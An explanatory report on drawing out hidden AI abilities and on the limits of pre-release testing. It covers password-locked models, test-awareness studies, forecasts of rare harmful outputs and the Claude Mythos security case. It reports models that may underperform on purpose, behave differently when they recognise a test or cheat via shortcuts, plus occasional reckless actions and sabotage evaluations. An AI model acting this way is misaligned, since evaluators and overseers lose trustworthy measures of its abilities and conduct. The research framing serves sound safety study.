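Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually measured an improvement by looking for a small model that had it and beat a larger model that didn't. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, had learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, fine-tuning therefore helped as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 20, while adding only about 0.1% to the compute originally used to train Toolformer.

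They sorted the improvements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent called LATS | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
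| Choosing a solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) found that most of the improvements it studied raised performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. The individual figures are very uncertain, and a gain on one test is a poor guide to gains on others, since a calculator doesn't help a model translate. The combined effect of several improvements is also unknown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that such techniques roughly triple the yearly growth in effective compute, from more than 10-fold to more than 30-fold. But developers apply many of the techniques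 before release, so the factor for a model already in use is probably smaller.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Nobody knows how much undiscovered ability an ordinary model has, so nobody can measure what share of it a method finds. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding known abilities in models. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-weight model to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-weight model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

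Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program. The multiple-choice exam MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a whole program. Examples from one branch of mathematics also unlocked hidden performance in the others, even when each branch had its own password.

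Poor examples worked less well, no matter how many there were. When the solutions came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own real level. This is a problem for any ability that exceeds what people can demonstrate.

Testers who have no good examples can still have the model attempt the task and reward its successes. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues collected 640 answers in each round and trained the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the weak behaviour rarely led to a right answer. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, 640 attempts give about 32 successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100,000, the chance of any success in 640 attempts is about 0.6%.

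A password is also a simple kind of lock. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real abilities may be hidden in more complicated ways and that a model may be less likely to find them by chance. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger lock, based on the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues used against hazardous biology knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts still recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked.

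In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training between 10 and 100 weights could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 7 billion weights, 10,000 is one in 700,000. It is hard to see how so few weights could store a new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

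*Bits That Count* develops this into a way to tell latent abilities from absent ones, by estimating how many bits of generally useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning. Eliciting a latent ability takes very few bits, sometimes only those in a single example, while teaching a new one to the same level takes orders of magnitude more. The theory behind the measure, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), is consistent with an experiment showing that a model that would have needed teaching can need only elicitation after training on related tasks. A developer with examples of a dangerous task could use this measure to find out how close its model is to being able to do it.

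### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. This puzzled the company because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI found much of the cause in the test software, as it explained in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and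 the model wrote only a sixth as much. (The 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so it exaggerates the improvement to compare it with 38.3%.)

Later models showed the same gap at a higher level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% in a standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The best score was 99.9% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their reasoning. At the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted. The new model scored less than eight points higher than its predecessor in the standard set-up, and switching to the adapted set-up raised its score by about 30 points.

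OpenAI's customers already had these settings, so the low scores mainly misled people who relied on the benchmark. A government agency that tests a model with generic software could likewise underestimate a dangerous ability.

The standard set-up treats all companies' models alike and excludes software written for one benchmark, which can do part of the model's work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted OpenAI's settings because they were general and open to all its customers, but ruled out set-ups built for the test. That rule is sensible for comparing models but less suitable for judging danger, because an attacker can build software for a particular target.

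Outsiders can find such set-ups too. Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%. The two results may come from different games, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Old ciphers

In autumn 2026, users of public models solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

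Church gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, tasks that different specialists normally do.

These cases are weaker evidence of a hidden ability than they may seem. Church said that ciphers like this one often go unattended because historians have more important problems, and that AI mostly adds persistence. Some of the letters may have stayed unread because few people had tried hard to read them. OpenAI may also have expected its model to be good at such puzzles. But the cases show how quickly users can explore an ability once a capable model is public. ARC Prize dates its first GPT-6 results to September 2, about two weeks before the run of solutions began.

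### Weights that anyone can download

Later discoveries matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall the weights after publishing them. People can apply new prompts, tools and scaffolds to the copies they already have, so developers deciding whether to publish have to allow for improvements that do not exist yet.

Many more people can afford such improvements than can afford pretraining. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the training compute, or under $500,000 for GPT-4, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or under $5,000. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that people who have the weights can use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that no reasonable prompt would.

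A developer might estimate that an open-weight model would need five times more training compute to become dangerous at some task. That margin may be too small, because most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied helped as much on at least one test as a more than fivefold increase in training compute. They suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the level of ability considered dangerous.

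The risk is smaller when an open-weight model is no better than closed models already in wide use, since users of those models will have found many of the same abilities. Published weights also let independent researchers look for dangers and prepare defences. Neither factor reduces the risk much if the open-weight model is the first to have a particular ability.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

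Developers have built some prompting techniques into their models. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply, so a user gains much less by asking for step-by-step reasoning than Kojima and colleagues did. If developers keep building in the techniques that work, users should have less to discover.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide some evidence on whether developers keep finding ways to draw more from the same pretraining. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceeded at each amount of pretraining compute. That score would rise over time if developers were doing this. It barely moved from one period to the next on four of six tests, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics. Base models were already close to the limit on a test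 of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions, so later training had much more to bring out in those areas.

The study compares different models with similar compute, so it cannot show how much one model improved after release. It also used the same test procedure throughout, which leaves out gains from new scaffolds and tools.

Those gains can still be very large. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted set-up multiplied GPT-6 Astra's best score by 1.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 1.4. The second ratio could not have been higher, because GPT-6.2 Astra already scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and the maximum is 100%. The lower ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that the gap between set-ups is shrinking, and a harder test might have shown a wider one.

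The evidence is consistent with a gap that is closing for short questions but remains wide for long tasks, where the result depends on what a model can remember and which tools it has. Better elicitation also doesn't reveal abilities on tasks that nobody tries. Church, for example, didn't need a new technique to read the letter of 1809. The number of tasks worth trying grows as models become more capable.

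## Why tests before release can miss abilities

Testers also have to decide which tasks to try, and they have fewer people and less time than the public will have. If a model reliably solves a kind of problem, it has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may only have lacked a better prompt or the right tool. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and this was true even of GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on ARC-AGI-3, which it got with OpenAI's own settings.

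Passing a test is not good evidence of an ability if the model guessed, remembered the answer or exploited a flaw in the scoring, or if the test demands less than the real job does. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score changes to software.

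Failing to find an ability is also evidence that the model lacks it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If their methods would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If their methods would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to 33%. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Developers rely on such results when they decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

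### What testers have time to try

Tests don't measure abilities that nobody thinks to test for. Testers also have little time to measure the abilities they do think of. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside organisations until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

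Harder tasks also cost more to prepare. Testers can find out how difficult a task is for people by paying experts to do it. If three experts attempt the same 50 tasks, and each task takes 40 hours, they need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

### When the hard tests run out

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if they get some questions right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Models that score 100% are just as hard to tell apart, and this matters more for safety. To rule out an ability, a developer needs a test that its model fails, because a model that passes everything might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

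METR compares models by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. One of METR's tasks, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. This takes human programmers about eight hours.

AI models had nearly exhausted this collection of tasks by March 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The top of the interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress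 even if time horizons double every four months. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but seven weeks later thought this much too conservative.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the same model. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Anthropic's tests had shown that earlier Claude models fell short of one of its capability thresholds, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. They said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't check their judgement as they could a failed test. Claude Mythos Preview later reached the top of Anthropic's security tests too.

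METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A computer can check whether a program works, but judging a research idea takes an expert, and even experts may disagree.

In one of the new tasks, models designed tests for AI systems and METR's staff marked the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Marks this coarse are hard to fit a trend to, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

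### Remembered answers

Models can also score well by remembering answers, since training text sometimes includes questions from published tests, as Elazar and colleagues found. This usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but it can also hide an improvement. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 60 of a test's 100 questions and can solve 10% of the rest, so it scores 64. Its successor, trained without those questions, solves 64 of the 100. The developer sees no change in the score, although the new model solves unfamiliar problems more than six times as often. Testers can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private, which makes testing more expensive.

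### No failures in 10,000 trials

Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour, because users make so many more attempts than testers do. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials and never see a dangerous answer. If the model gives one with probability p each time, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

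(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/10,000 ≈ 3/10,000.

If testers run 10,000 trials and see no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the model gives them at a rate of no more than about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

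The true rate may be zero, or it may be far below the limit and still high enough to matter. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have a 99% chance of finding nothing, yet the public would get about 100 such answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it understates the risk from people who search for weak points.

### Forecasting from the most extreme results

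Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test query. Instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful, they measured the probability that the query would produce a harmful answer. A model might refuse a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these would be in a larger set of queries:

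1. They calculate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query. They can do this from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a particular harmful answer, or by generating many answers and counting.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the scores to expect from rarer queries.

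On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest query | −log₁₀ of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

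A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries would probably include one that works about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of experiments, some with only 100 test queries, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. Some were much further off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they falsely reassure developers. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to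 all the queries.

The method also worked for dispositions. The researchers varied a model's background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about five percentage points on average.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 10,000 trials to 100 million uses a day is a ten-thousandfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, although attackers adapt and users find new applications. And the method works only for behaviours that testers have already thought of and can recognise in an answer.

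### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead because models notice that they are being tested. In research METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that the environment looked fake or that the task was a trap. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it.

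A model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single task.

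*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. All six models in the study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

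Developers therefore can't correct for test recognition with a fixed adjustment. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that developers should publish the size and direction of the effect. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it said little about how the model's behaviour changed.

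### What better testing recovers

Developers can combine several testing methods, so that one finds what another misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring catches some rare and unforeseen behaviour because it covers far more cases than a test, and the cases are real. But by the time it finds a problem in a model the public is using, the harm may already have happened. If three methods each independently missed 20% of problems, only 0.8% would get past all three. But methods that rely on the same list of dangers are not independent, and a danger missing from the list could get past all of them.

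Outside evaluators bring ideas that the developer may not have had, and they have less reason to want a good result. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the British government's tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company.

How much outside evaluators can find and publish depends on the developer. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. They could then find problems that arise long before release by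 testing earlier checkpoints and examining how the company monitors its own use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do the work itself.

Testers can also examine a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous requests. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers learn about its safeguards but not whether it could give a correct explanation. The helpful-only version reveals abilities that refusals would hide, but not those that need a better prompt or tool. It also doesn't show how often the released version would comply.

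A safety margin makes a mistake less harmful, though it doesn't recover the information that tests missed. Several developers applied one in 2025 when they added safeguards to models without proof of danger, including Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66. If a company had decided to add safeguards at 40 hours, the model would have been well below that level by the central estimate but above it by the upper limit. A cautious company would act on the upper limit, but it would then sometimes restrict a harmless model, and would do so more often the less precise its tests were.

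## The security abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, because its testers had found that it was exceptionally good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written on Anthropic's behalf, states that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to do this and attributes the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

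### From finding flaws to exploiting them

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability (a flaw that leaves a program open to misuse) and then write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported the results on March 6. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic concluded that Claude was "much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them".

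A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written working exploits 181 times on the same task and gained partial control 29 more times. According to Anthropic's system card, the test had 250 trials, five from each of 50 starting points, so the model wrote working exploits in about 72% of them.

Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, whichever starting point the model had. Anthropic ran the test without some of the browser's usual defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

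Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, scored higher when the two flaws were removed from the test. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised them as the most promising flaws and spent its attempts on them, but couldn't turn them into exploits. A tester who had used only the original version of the test would have underestimated the model.

Carlini and colleagues then tested Mythos Preview on previously undiscovered flaws, because it had nearly reached the top of their existing tests and could not have memorised flaws that were unknown when it was trained. They reported that it could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and browser. The oldest it found was 27 years old. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

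Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so it could later prove that it had them in April. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

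### The restricted release

Signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, which they began to do on February 24. Carlini, who stress-tests models for the company, first tried it on a laptop between events at a wedding in Bali, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Logan Graham, who leads the company's 15-person red team, told Bloomberg that "within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different", as quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*

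Anthropic's staff had therefore been using Mythos Preview for about ten days when the company published its comparison of Opus 4.6's ability to find security flaws with its ability to exploit them. The comparison was accurate for Opus 4.6, but it was already out of date as a guide to what Anthropic's models could do.

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic provided $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic aimed to let defenders fix flaws before other models could find them. Its formal safety policy did not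 require the restriction, so the company made the decision on its own judgement.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, in which it must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

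AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full takeover has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

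In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, two checkpoints with the same chance of completing The Last Ones would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, make a real improvement more likely.

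Anthropic had given its partners the later checkpoint on April 7, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's first results, though independent and careful, therefore understated the abilities of the model that partners were already using.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that the ability was a by-product and suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending computer systems. Such training would be easy to set up, since there is plenty of free software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic had also built many suitable exercises for its own safety tests. Millidge points out that the model improved most in security, somewhat less in programming and even less in most other areas, and argues that a spike in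 one ability usually comes from training aimed at it.

Millidge calls this highly speculative and has no inside information. The pattern of scores is weak evidence, because small general gains in reliability can also add up to a large gain on a task with many steps, such as writing an exploit. Anthropic's capability index rose faster with Mythos Preview than before, so the gains were not confined to security.

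But Anthropic said only that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, so its programming exercises could still have included some security problems. Some readers assumed a broader claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for example, says that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Outsiders would need to see the training tasks to know whether any involved security. If Millidge is right, Anthropic meant to improve the ability, and at most the size of the improvement was unexpected.

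### Whether the jump was exaggerated

Many people questioned Anthropic's alarm when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), published four weeks after the April announcement, reported that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a similar model. GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders, and no wave of catastrophic attacks followed.

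Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in June and found two reasons the models had looked so similar. Some comparisons used the earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Harder benchmarks appeared only after the announcement, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any in the same set-up. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, but the academics who created ExploitBench checked its results and transcripts.

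To put these results on one scale, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview's jump in exploitation ability was real and larger than GPT-5.5's.

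The evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws is much weaker. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

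### What earlier trends predicted

The blogger Scott Alexander argued that the progress was mostly continuous. Scores on Cybench, a set of security challenges, had risen from 17% to 100% in 18 months, and a poorly chosen benchmark can make such steady progress look sudden. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview partly support this:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
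| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 (first checkpoint) |
| Less serious crashes caused in about 7,000 tests of open-source software | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers in the same 7,000 tests | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits in the Firefox test | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 trials |

The first three measures improved as someone might have expected from a new generation of models. The last two went from almost nothing to something an attacker could use. A forecaster who tracked crashes would have seen the ability growing but still had to guess when models would progress from causing crashes to achieving takeovers.

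In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's argument and accepts part of it. He and others had expected such a model fairly soon, but he thinks its timing and suddenness surprised even Anthropic. His explanation is that Anthropic had worked out how to train a larger model usefully, which added a gain from size to the usual improvement over time. A trend fitted to models of roughly constant size would not have included the gain from size.

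AISI's forecasts also suggest that the main error was about when these abilities would arrive. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on security tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, were doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not tell by how much, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

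Trends therefore suggested that models would reach Mythos Preview's level, but later than April 2026. On Epoch AI's scale, the trend would have reached that level around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Even this estimate overstates what forecasters could have predicted, because Epoch AI built the scale afterwards and included benchmarks that did not exist in April. The evidence available at the time was less informative, since Cybench could not measure improvement beyond a score of 100% and the Firefox results from March suggested that models were still weak at exploitation.

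### An unplanned ability, found before public release

If Anthropic's account of the training is right, Mythos Preview is one of the clearest examples of a dangerous ability that a developer did not plan. It also shows that the previous model's results can give little warning of such an ability.

The case also counts against the fear that developers will unknowingly release models with such abilities. Anthropic found this one within hours of the internal release, well before any public release, and restricted the model. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to find it, because a team was already looking for this ability and a working exploit is easy to verify. An ability whose results take months to appear would be harder to detect.

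Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how much risk early versions of Claude Mythos Preview posed when it first let staff use them. It had shared such versions with some outside pilot users too. These versions occasionally took reckless actions, and their greater skill made those actions more dangerous. Anthropic's tests during training poorly imitated the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems arose.

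### Claude Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor to Project Glasswing's partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards that redirect requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both versions on June 12 because of US export controls, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

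Security ability did not jump again with Mythos 5, which succeeded 36.7% of the time on a benchmark of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic reported another ability that it had not explicitly trained. Using reasoning alone, its Mythos models outperformed sophisticated models built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

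## Dispositions that developers did not foresee

Anthropic noticed within hours that Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at breaking into software, but it took longer to understand the model's occasional recklessness. Developers have even less evidence for forecasting dispositions such as recklessness than for forecasting abilities.

### Why conduct is harder to foresee than ability

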